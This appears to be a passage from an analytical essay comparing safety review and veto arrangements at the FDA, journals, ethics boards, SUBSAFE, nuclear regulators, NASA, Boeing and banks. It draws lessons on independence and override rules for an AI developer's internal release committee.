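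Pennings and colleagues work for a consultancy that advises companies on these applications, so they have an interest in finding that better preparation would have helped. Even so, two thirds of the failures in their sample were withdrawals, which a count of formal refusals would miss. Canada's figures are similar. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, the regulator approved 257 of 272 new substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Companies withdrew 11 submissions after the regulator found gaps in the data that would have prevented approval.

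Delays in medicine are long partly because trials on people take time, but Heron's team can repeat its filter test in two weeks. If an AI committee asked for evidence that took 435 days to gather, most models would fall well behind their rivals in the meantime. The product team would then have a strong reason to prepare, but the chief executive would also have a strong reason to override the committee.

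### Publishing the refusals

A refusal can help other companies improve their evidence if they learn the reasons for it. For most of its history, the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential and left disclosure to the companies that received them. Chahal and colleagues found that companies disclosed the existence of only 16 of 103 refuse-to-file letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. In September it released another 89 and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that the agency then stopped for three months in 2026 and resumed in July with 14 letters, while doubts remained about whether it could legally release the letters. Some letters contradicted what companies had said. For example, PharmaVoice reports that the FDA's reasons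 for rejecting a Corcept Therapeutics drug differed from the account Corcept gave investors.

Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal researcher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that published letters help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes, as Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. This is plausible, but it is too early to see the effect, because drug trials take years and few companies can have planned and finished one since the first letters came out.

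Readers can also draw the wrong conclusions from the letters. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) counted quality or manufacturing problems in 150 of the first 202 letters. Sacks and colleagues had found that only 23 of 151 refused drugs were satisfactory on safety and benefit and failed solely over manufacturing or labelling. The two counts use different rules, since the first can include a letter that also cites a failed trial. The first batch of letters also covered only drugs that the FDA later approved, so it left out companies that never showed that their drugs worked. The FDA had blacked out much of the text in many letters, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*.

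An AI developer that published only its repaired releases would create the same false impression. The problem is easier to solve inside the company, because the committee can send each refusal and its reasons to every product team.

First-time failures may have become less common. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, cites an Avalere Health analysis in which 37% of drugs and biological products received a complete response letter in the 2018–2022 cycle, compared with the 50% Sacks and colleagues found earlier. Companies may have learned what the FDA wants, but the earlier study excluded biological products, and by 2018 the FDA was approving many drugs on fewer trials.

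### When the FDA accepted fewer trials

If companies produce only as much evidence as they need, they should produce less when the standard falls. US lawmakers have gradually allowed the FDA more flexibility since the 1980s, partly to speed up access to drugs for rare and serious diseases. By 2015–2017, two pivotal trials supported only about 53% of approvals. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which gave the agency more freedom to approve a drug on a single trial.

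Narayan and colleagues studied new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, 59% of the approvals rested on three or more trials. By 2024 the figure was 6%, and 69% rested on a single trial. This fits the persuasion model's prediction that a developer has no reason to exceed the standard.

Other changes could have produced the same decline. The pandemic disrupted trials, and a shift towards drugs for rare diseases would reduce the number of trials because patients are hard to find. Narayan and colleagues say they cannot establish whether the new policies caused the decline. The number of trials is also a crude measure of evidence, since one large trial can be more informative than three small ones. Still, a decline is what we would expect if the incentive argument is right, and lower demands explain it more easily than companies losing interest in approval.

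Companies also behave differently when poor reporting has no practical consequence. Missing the one-year deadline for posting trial results on the US public registry can bring fines of up to $10,000 a day. By 2021 the FDA had sent only four notices of noncompliance and collected none of an estimated $19 billion in potential fines. Even among trials that did report, results appeared on average more than a year after the trial's main completion date in every year that Narayan and colleagues studied.

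A drug company risks losing the approval if it leaves essential results out of its application, but has risked almost nothing by posting results late. This is not a controlled comparison, because universities and hospitals run many of the registered trials and have less money at stake. But it suggests that requiring developers to document their tests will have little effect if nobody acts when the documents are missing.

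### Trial registration

Researchers have to register a trial's main outcome in advance, but the registry does not judge whether the trial is any good. Registration is therefore mainly a test of commitment rather than of refusing weak submissions, even though major medical journals enforce it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

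Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another measure of heart health. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have been reported as successes, close to the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that committing to a main outcome in advance caused the drop in reported successes.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked several other explanations. About 60% of the trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Industry was involved in nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more closely involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration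 caused the change.

The dates in their data are another reason for doubt, because 12 of the 25 later trials first received funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Their investigators could not have registered before the work began, and many were probably collecting data by the time they did. Registration could still have stopped them from changing which outcome they reported at the end, but it is less likely to have influenced the trials' design.

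A low success rate is also normal for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that only 33 of 120 such trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The early heart trials look unusually successful by comparison, as one would expect if some investigators had picked their outcomes after seeing the data.

Fewer positive results suggest more honest reporting, but they don't show that the trials were better run. Kaplan and Irvin also found that papers documented trials more fully. The share with a diagram accounting for participants at each stage rose from 17% to 56%, and the share naming a main outcome rose from 77% to 100%. These details help a reviewer find problems, but they don't make a badly designed trial informative.

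For an AI developer, registering tests would be cheap and would not require a veto.

### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, a format that the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013, researchers submit their study plan to a journal before they collect any data. Reviewers can reject the plan or ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the finished study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

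Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* reports that they found positive results in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. A rate of 96% is hard to believe in a field where researchers are supposed to be testing uncertain ideas.

The gap could come from the fixed plan, from reviewers rejecting weak plans, or from the promise to publish, which removes the need for an exciting result. It could also come from the choice of studies, since researchers may use the format to test ideas they doubt, for example by trying to repeat an earlier finding. The comparison alone can't separate these effects.

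Plain preregistration helps separate the effect of commitment from that of refusal, because researchers record a plan but nobody has to approve it. In a study also described in *Preregistration in practice*, Schäfer and Schwarz found that preregistered papers in psychology, including Registered Reports, had a median effect size (the strength of a relationship or difference) of 0.16, against 0.36 for other papers. Within the preregistered group, the average was 0.18 for Registered Reports and 0.22 for plain preregistration. Most of the reduction therefore seems to accompany committing to a plan, and the power to refuse the plan adds little.

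That result concerns exaggeration, but a reviewer who makes a researcher use a better measure may improve the study without reducing its effect. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study that looked at quality more directly. In it, 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, using 19 criteria. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about equal for novelty. Half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal, so the difference is less likely to come from better researchers choosing the format.

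These ratings are the clearest sign in the research literature that early review improves the work itself. They don't isolate the effect of the threat of refusal, because the ordinary papers also lacked the commitment. Isolating it would require asking reviewers to rate both Registered Reports and preregistered papers of otherwise similar quality.

Preregistration can also produce paperwork that changes little. Toth and colleagues found in *Preregistration in practice* that 72% of preregistered studies explained their choice of sample size, compared with 29% of other studies, but the studies that gave an explanation did not have larger samples. A committee that requires Heron's team to justify the size of its filter test could likewise receive a well-written explanation while the test remains too small.

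Ordinary journals can also reject papers, and this power has often made the published evidence worse. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, but only 48% of those with negative results. An author who expects editors to prefer positive results has a reason to look for them, or to not submit the study at all.

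An AI committee could create the same incentive if it approved models with good scores and refused those with bad ones, while product teams chose which tests to report. It can't copy the journals' solution in full, because it can't promise to release a model whatever the tests find. But it can approve the test plan before anyone knows the results, or reject a weak one while there is still time to change it. It could also agree not to penalise a team for finding a fault, so that a failed test leads to repairs and a prompt second review.

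### Ethics committees

Research ethics committees resemble an AI developer's review body more closely than the FDA or a journal does. Universities and hospitals appoint them, often from their own staff, and researchers need their approval before starting most studies on people. In the United States, where the committees are called institutional review boards, the institution's leaders can stop a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has vetoed.

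Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large American medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews. They paid less attention to the risks. Half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Among studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address how the researchers would reduce it.

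These changes had some value, because a clear consent form protects participants. But a board can correct a form in a meeting, while judging a medical risk takes expertise and evidence that may not be in the file. An AI committee could develop the same habit, rewriting Heron's system card but leaving the filter test unchanged.

The figures may make the boards look more careless than they were, because members could have settled some points before the meeting. The boards also often asked for changes to a study's design or methods. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* describes this as outside their usual role, but such requests are the most likely to produce better evidence. The study does not show whether researchers' later submissions improved as a result.

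*Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* found that boards also vary in their knowledge, procedures and interpretation of the regulations. It warns that fear of liability can lead them to impose unnecessary standards and slow useful research. A developer with a single committee would avoid disagreements between boards, but the committee's decisions could still vary with who attended or how recently something had gone wrong. If product teams can't predict what the committee will accept, they have less reason to improve their files in advance.

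Research on ethics committees has concentrated on how they work. Abbott and Grady's systematic review (2011) of studies of American boards found that researchers had rarely measured outcomes, such as whether review protects participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers the boards' members and their expertise. Such protection is hard to measure because serious harm to participants is uncommon and nearly all comparable studies go through a board, which leaves few unreviewed studies for comparison.

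An AI developer would face the same difficulty with catastrophes, but it could measure how the committee affects the evidence in submissions. For each request, it could record whether the product team ran a new test, changed the safeguards, restricted the release or only rewrote the document. It could also have outside experts compare files from before and after the committee gained its veto, without telling them which were which.

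## Independence: how submarines, nuclear plants, spaceflight and aviation arrange it

Heron's reviewers, like many members of research ethics committees, work for the organisation whose projects they judge. If the product head can cut their budget, block their promotions or keep the test logs from them, she may rarely face a refusal that she needs to override. The organisations that run submarines, reactors, spacecraft and airliners have tried to make reviewers independent while keeping many of them on the payroll.

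Independence has several parts, and a reviewer can have some without the others:

- The reporting line determines who gives the reviewers orders. Heron's reviewers lack independence here if they answer to the product head.
- The budget determines whether they can hire staff and run their own tests.
- Career prospects depend on who sets their pay, promotes them and decides whether they keep their jobs, including after they leave the committee.
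- Access to data means that they can get the raw results themselves, without relying on what the product team sends.
- Technical competence means that they can find a fault that nobody has pointed out to them.
- The override rule determines who can go ahead despite their refusal, and what that person has to do first.

Reviewers who know more about a model can be less independent. The engineers who built Heron know it best but have the most to lose from a refusal, while an outsider loses nothing by refusing but may not know which logs to ask for.

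### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the US Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. The spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

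The Navy already had evidence that the joints were bad. The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique, and 14% fell below standard. That rate suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine, and if the inspectors chose the joints at random, the number was probably between 250 and 600. But the yard tested only as many joints as it could without delaying the submarine, and the Thresher went to sea.

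Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep water out and bring the submarine back to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope makes it clear which pipes and valves need certification and what certification means.

Three offices at the Navy's engineering headquarters share responsibility for submarine safety. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance. The technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The submarine safety and quality assurance office audits the organisations that do the work, including headquarters. Before a submarine goes on sea trials, the program manager presents a file of evidence to a senior officer, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop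 the process until a problem is resolved.

For a new submarine, the senior officer who signs is the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, whose organisation is also responsible for getting submarines built, so he is hardly neutral. The two other offices provide the protection, because he must verify that everyone agrees and resolve any dissent before he signs. U.S. Navy briefing slides call this arrangement "separation of powers".

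#### Objective quality evidence

The file consists largely of what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. *UFC 4-390-01*, a set of US defence criteria, defines this as a "statement of fact", and the usual definition adds that it must be verifiable by observation, measurement or test. On a submarine it includes weld forms, pressure-test results and assembly records, signed by the workers who did the job. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without this evidence, however skilled the workers or good their work.

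Even a perfect weld therefore cannot support certification if its form is missing. The shipyard has to inspect or test the weld again, replace it, or ask the technical authority to accept an exception, which Sullivan says is unusual. Any of these is likely to cost far more than filling in the form at the time, particularly if other equipment now blocks access to the weld, so workers have a reason to produce the record as they go. After the submarine enters service, anyone who opens a certified system for maintenance also has to record the work, and the people who authorise, perform and certify it all sign.

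If Heron's committee adopted this rule, it would treat a filter test with missing logs as if it had never been run, even if everyone remembered the result. The rule doesn't cover whether the test was a good one, so the committee would have to judge that separately. Welding has established standards for a sound joint, but AI developers have few comparable standards for a sound evaluation.

A missing record is easy to spot, but a complete record can also be false, and somebody has to repeat the test to find out. Elaine Thomas, the head of metallurgy at a Tacoma foundry that cast steel for submarine hulls, falsified strength and toughness results between 1985 and 2017. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. Prosecutors did not claim that any hull had failed, but the Navy had relied on her signed results for decades before a colleague noticed that some looked suspicious.

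#### Keeping the auditors strict

The Navy made its safety and quality office an independent organisation in September 1985, more than 20 years after SUBSAFE began. The new office's audits found discrepancies, and some parts covered by the programme failed. In response, the Navy's chief engineer appointed a group of senior experts, who found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy concluded that safety organisations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure, which suggests that the original arrangement had not fully provided either.

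The Navy now checks work at several levels. U.S. Navy slides show the shipyard inspecting its own work, a local government office overseeing the yard, and headquarters auditing both. The auditors include experts from other shipyards, research centres and program offices, according to *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs*, a Navy news item on DVIDS. These experts know where mistakes usually occur, but an auditor from another shipyard may expect someone from the yard she is auditing to inspect her own yard next year.

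Competence is hard to maintain. Facing cuts and an ageing workforce, Sullivan's organisation hired more than 1,000 engineers from 1998, for a net gain of only 300. He told Congress he was still concerned about whether it could adequately check submarine work in the near future. An office that has the right to refuse approval but too few engineers has to accept more of each submission without checking it.

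#### What the loss record can prove

Sullivan's main evidence that SUBSAFE works is that the Navy has lost far fewer submarines since 1963. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13 in those 40 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000.

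However, the rate of losses had already fallen before SUBSAFE began. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War: the Cochino in 1949 after battery explosions, the Stickleback in 1958 after a collision, and the Thresher. At the postwar rate, about seven losses would have been expected over 40 years, with about a 1% chance of one or none.

The comparison is weaker still for the failures that SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. Of the three submarines lost after the war, only the Thresher is likely to have sunk because of such a failure. If SUBSAFE had no effect, one such loss in the 18 years from 1946 to 1963 would imply about two in the next 40, with an 11% chance of none. The Navy also started the programme because of the Thresher, so counting that loss may make the earlier period look more dangerous than it was. The record is what we would expect if SUBSAFE works, but better designs,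 better training and some luck could also have produced it.

An accident in 2005 gives more direct support. The USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died, but the damaged submarine reached the surface, which is the ability that SUBSAFE certifies.

### Nuclear safety committees

Condition 13 of the standard site licence requires each British nuclear operator to set up a nuclear safety committee. The committee is an internal reviewer, and the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), does not allow it to hold a veto. ONR reissued its guide for inspecting these committees in March 2026.

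The committee has at least seven members, at least one of them independent. At least five must attend each meeting, including an independent member. ONR does not count people as independent if they benefit from the operator in any way beyond their committee fees, which excludes employees, consultants and contractors. The operator chooses the members, but ONR can make it remove a member. ONR also approves the committee's terms of reference, so the operator cannot narrow them on its own.

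The operator sends safety cases and the most important plant modifications to the committee. ONR also wants the committee to look at staffing, outsourcing and safety culture, which may reveal problems that no single safety case would. The committee can advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend rejecting it, but ONR says operators should not ask the committee to "agree, endorse or approve" anything. Managers and the board decide, and they remain responsible for safety.

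#### When the operator rejects the advice

An operator that rejects the committee's advice, even in part, must notify ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. It must also record its reasons in the minutes of the meeting where it made the decision and share them with the committee's chair. ONR receives a full record of every committee meeting within 14 days, so it would probably notice if the operator failed to report a rejection. Under another licence condition, ONR can order the operator to shut down a plant.

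The committee's advice has force because the operator would have to justify ignoring it to a regulator that can close the site. If an AI developer copied the committee but had no such regulator, its chief executive could reject the advice without justifying the decision to anyone. The developer could require her to justify it to the board, but the board also wants the company to succeed.

The duty to notify covers only points that ONR classes as advice, meaning that ignoring them could seriously harm nuclear safety or break the licence conditions. Other points go into the minutes, and the operator can reject them without telling ONR. Members who want to avoid a confrontation could therefore present a serious doubt as something for the operator to consider rather than as advice.

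ONR also allows a faster route for urgent safety proposals that the committee would normally consider at a full meeting. The operator may not use this route for commercial convenience. It must consult as many members as practicable and bring the proposal to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. An AI developer would need a similar rule, because a security fix may be too urgent to delay for a week, and product teams will be tempted to call other changes urgent.

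Assessors employed by the operator, not the committee, check the calculations. These engineers had no part in writing the safety case and report to different managers from those who did. They have the time and access to examine a case in detail, but the operator pays their salaries. The committee has at least one outsider but relies more than the assessors do on the papers it receives. The two jobs are separate under ONR's guide, so an error has to get past both groups.

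#### The hole at Davis-Besse

American nuclear plants have traditionally had a committee of plant staff that advises the plant manager, and a second committee at the company level. Under the standard rules that many plants adopted, the manager could settle a disagreement with the plant committee, but a vice president and the company committee had to receive written notice of the disagreement within 24 hours.

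The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had this kind of internal review as well as quality assurance staff. In March 2002 workers there found a cavity about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick remained there, and it was never meant to hold the pressure.

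Rust had been clogging filters inside the reactor building since 1999, and managers had repeatedly postponed a 1990 proposal to cut openings through which staff could inspect the lid. The internal reviewers did not connect these warning signs or stop the plant. Formal review also failed to prevent the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the disaster, despite formal compliance.

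The outside regulator did little better. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked plants with similar risks to inspect their reactor lids by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then let the plant run until the following February. In December 2002 the Commission's inspector general concluded that the Commission had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe should have been enough. Although it was independent, the Commission had put on itself the same burden of proof that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had faced.

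The operator, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had misled the Commission about the inspections, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million. The Commission had a separate reporting line, its own budget and the legal power to close the plant, but it relied on FirstEnergy for information about the lid's condition.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of foam had broken off the fuel tank at launch and made a hole in the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the engineers had had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

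The Board found that NASA's safety staff were too dependent on the shuttle programme, which paid for much of their work. It recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to grant exceptions to technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to control the shuttle's safety staff and have its own resources.

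The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held up SUBSAFE, which NASA was already studying before the accident, as a model. In August 2002, a joint NASA and Navy team began examining how SUBSAFE certifies submarines, and it issued an interim report that December (NASA, 2002). A later report listed stronger independent safety organisations, with a larger role in critical decisions, among the options (NASA, 2003), but NASA had not yet changed its own safety review.

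#### Technical authority and formal dissent

NASA set up its technical authority in the following years and reorganised it in 2006. It now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding and reporting lines are independent of the programmes they check. When a decision puts people at risk, the technical authorities have to agree, the people taking the risk have to consent, and the programme manager has to formally accept the risk. The manager cannot simply overrule an authority that objects.

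At NASA, any team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while recording the disagreement, or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the manager and the technical authority at the next level review the matter together. If they can't settle it, it moves up another level, as far as NASA's administrator, who makes the final decision. This lets a junior engineer take a disagreement past her own manager, but it is useful only if she believes that somebody will listen and that filing a dissent won't hurt her career.

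#### Starliner's empty return

Boeing's Starliner capsule publicly tested these arrangements. In June 2024 it carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a flight planned to last about eight days. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

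Engineers spent the summer trying to work out whether Starliner could bring the crew home. They found that a Teflon part swelled when it overheated and restricted the flow of propellant, but they could not predict how much use the thrusters would tolerate. Boeing's managers were convinced by August that the return would be safe, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). But on 24 August NASA decided to bring the capsule back empty. The astronauts stayed on the station until SpaceX's Crew Dragon took them home in March 2025.

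NASA refused Starliner's crewed return because nobody had shown it was safe enough, without claiming that the thrusters would fail. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that Ken Bowersox, then NASA's head of space operations, said NASA did not know how far it could use the thrusters before running into a problem. The safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence" and accepted that this would slow things down. Officials described the decision as unanimous.

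Starliner's safe landing in September did not make the refusal a mistake. NASA officials said that the crew would have been safe aboard, but investigators later found that a different thruster had failed during the descent, leaving no backup in one direction. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes their conclusion that losing the one remaining thruster "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

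#### What the investigators found

In February 2026 NASA released a 312-page report on the flight by an independent team that had interviewed 66 people. It gives a much less flattering account of how NASA reached the decision. Some witnesses felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One told the team, according to Spaceflight Now, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." In 2024 the program manager, Steve Stich, denied that there was yelling in the meetings he described, but people told the investigators that there was.

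These are selected quotations from people looking back on a bitter dispute. Jared Isaacman, who presented the report as administrator, took office only in December 2025 and was criticising decisions made under his predecessors. But the unanimity officials reported in 2024 is also weak evidence of open debate, because people who have stopped speaking up do not vote against a decision.

The launch is harder to defend than the return. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without solving the underlying heat problem. The investigators wrote that this mischaracterised the severity of the risk. The technical authorities and the dissent process were already in place, but they did not stop the launch.

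One likely reason for the difference is that refusing to bring the crew home on Starliner was easier than refusing the launch. In August 2024 NASA had another way to bring them back, using two seats on the next Crew Dragon after several more months in orbit. Refusing the launch would have further delayed a capsule that NASA badly wanted as a second means of transport. Isaacman said that NASA had let this goal "influence engineering and operational decisions", according to NASA's announcement of the report. Starliner had also been within six months of its scheduled launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the launch, so the people who might have objected had worked under deadline pressure for years.

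NASA also lacked some of the information it needed to object. It had bought Starliner largely as a service, and the investigators found that this hands-off contract left it knowing too little about the design. SpaceQ (2026) lists selective data sharing among the report's findings. It also describes a flaw in the propulsion system, which was supposed to survive two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The design had not met this requirement since early development, but nobody identified the problem until shortly before the crewed launch. An AI developer's review body could similarly lack information if it had to judge a model that another company had trained.

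It was also unclear who decided, because NASA's crew transport programme, its space station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles. NASA's safety advisory panel found that the confusion lasted longer because nobody had declared a mishap or a close call after docking. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that a declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. Instead, the crew transport programme at first investigated itself. Isaacman wrote in a letter quoted by EarthSky that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap. Wattles (2026), in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*, reports that he called the self-investigation "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". A product team can avoid outside review in a similar way by classifying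 an update as minor.

NASA has since classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes. NASA's inspector general reported in June 2026 that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March, according to *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026). The inspector general attributed the schedule pressure partly to NASA's excessive faith in hardware that had worked before, according to *NASA IG cites overconfidence and unrealistic schedules for Starliner woes* (2026). As of late September 2026, NASA planned an uncrewed flight around December or January, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026). Astronauts will not fly on Starliner until 2028, according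 to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new airliner. American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of this work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of such employees under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. They represent the FAA when they decide whether a part meets the rules, but Boeing pays them.

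These employees know the aircraft well and can see data that an outsider might never think to request. Their weakness is that Boeing controls their careers. The consequences became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing had a clear warning in 2016, two years before the first crash, when 39% of the authorised employees who responded to an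 internal survey said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Those under pressure may have been more likely to respond, or too afraid to, so the true share could be lower or higher.

In December 2020, Congress prohibited manufacturers from interfering with these employees, gave the FAA more say over their appointment, and ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The expert panel reported in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. By then, Boeing had reorganised how it supervised its authorised employees, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

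The panel's finding matters for AI developers because these employees already had protections that an AI company's reviewers usually lack, including a legal duty to a regulator and a ban on interference. A manager who wants to punish a reviewer can wait until the next pay round, when it will be hard to prove why the reviewer got a smaller rise.

A month before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers had removed the plug at Boeing's factory to repair nearby rivets, but Boeing had no record of the removal, so no document prompted anyone to check the bolts. SUBSAFE requires a record whenever someone opens a certified system so that such checks aren't missed.

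The FAA can take back powers it has delegated. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. FAA inspectors can therefore compare their results with those of Boeing's staff to see whether the latter have become too lenient.

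### Model validation in banks

Banks have the closest equivalent to a committee that reviews models. They use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a model that understates risk lets traders take more of it. American regulators issued guidance in 2011 that called for "effective challenge" from people who could identify a model's limitations and get them corrected. They said such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, which cover most of the parts of independence listed above.

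In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance on model risk took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Validators have to be independent of a model's developers and owners, with enough standing in the bank to challenge them and access to the board to escalate concerns. A senior manager takes responsibility for the whole system. The bank may use a model with known weaknesses if it limits or adjusts for them, much as an AI developer might restrict a release.

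An independent validator can still yield to pressure, as JPMorgan's model reviewers probably did in 2012. A trading unit that was exceeding its risk limit proposed a new model that roughly halved its measured risk, and the reviewers approved it in January. The bank's own inquiry later found that they had probably felt pressure to finish quickly, and that the model relied on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The unit's trades went on to lose more than $6 billion. The faulty model was not the only cause, but it hid part of the risk and made the unit appear to be within its limit.

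### Who may refuse, and who may override

| System | Who may refuse | On what evidence | Who may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | The program manager, the technical authority or the safety office | A missing record, or work that does not meet a requirement | Nobody until someone resolves the issue, though the technical authority can accept an exception |
| British nuclear safety committee | The committee can only recommend rejection | A safety case or plan that it considers inadequate | The operator, which has to explain itself to a regulator that can shut the plant |
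| American plant committee | The committee can only object | A safety concern about the plant or a proposed change | The plant manager, with written notice to a vice president and the company committee |
| NASA | The technical authorities, or the crew by withholding consent | Unmet requirements or a risk they do not accept | A higher level of management, and finally the administrator |
| Boeing's authorised employees | The employee acting for the FAA, or the FAA itself | Failure to show that the design meets the rules | The FAA, but not Boeing's managers |
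| Bank model validation | Validators can object, and the person or committee that approves the model can refuse | Weak data, faulty assumptions or poor results | The approving body, usually with limits on how the bank uses the model |

Nobody has shown how much harm any of these systems prevents. The strongest cases for effectiveness are SUBSAFE, the British committees, and NASA's decision to bring Starliner back without its crew. In all three, the people who wanted to proceed had to show that it was safe, and the reviewer could object without proving that an accident would happen. Someone outside the project also set the standard or had to agree to relax it. In SUBSAFE, that is the technical authority. In Britain, an operator cannot change its committee's terms of reference without ONR's agreement.

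Most of these systems let someone override the reviewer, but never privately. An operator who rejects the committee's advice has to write down the reasons and send them to a body that can act on them. NASA's managers have to take a dispute to people less tied to the schedule. This discourages overrides without giving a reviewer who is wrong the final say. It works only if the person who receives the explanation has priorities other than launching, which was doubtful at NASA before Starliner's first crewed flight.

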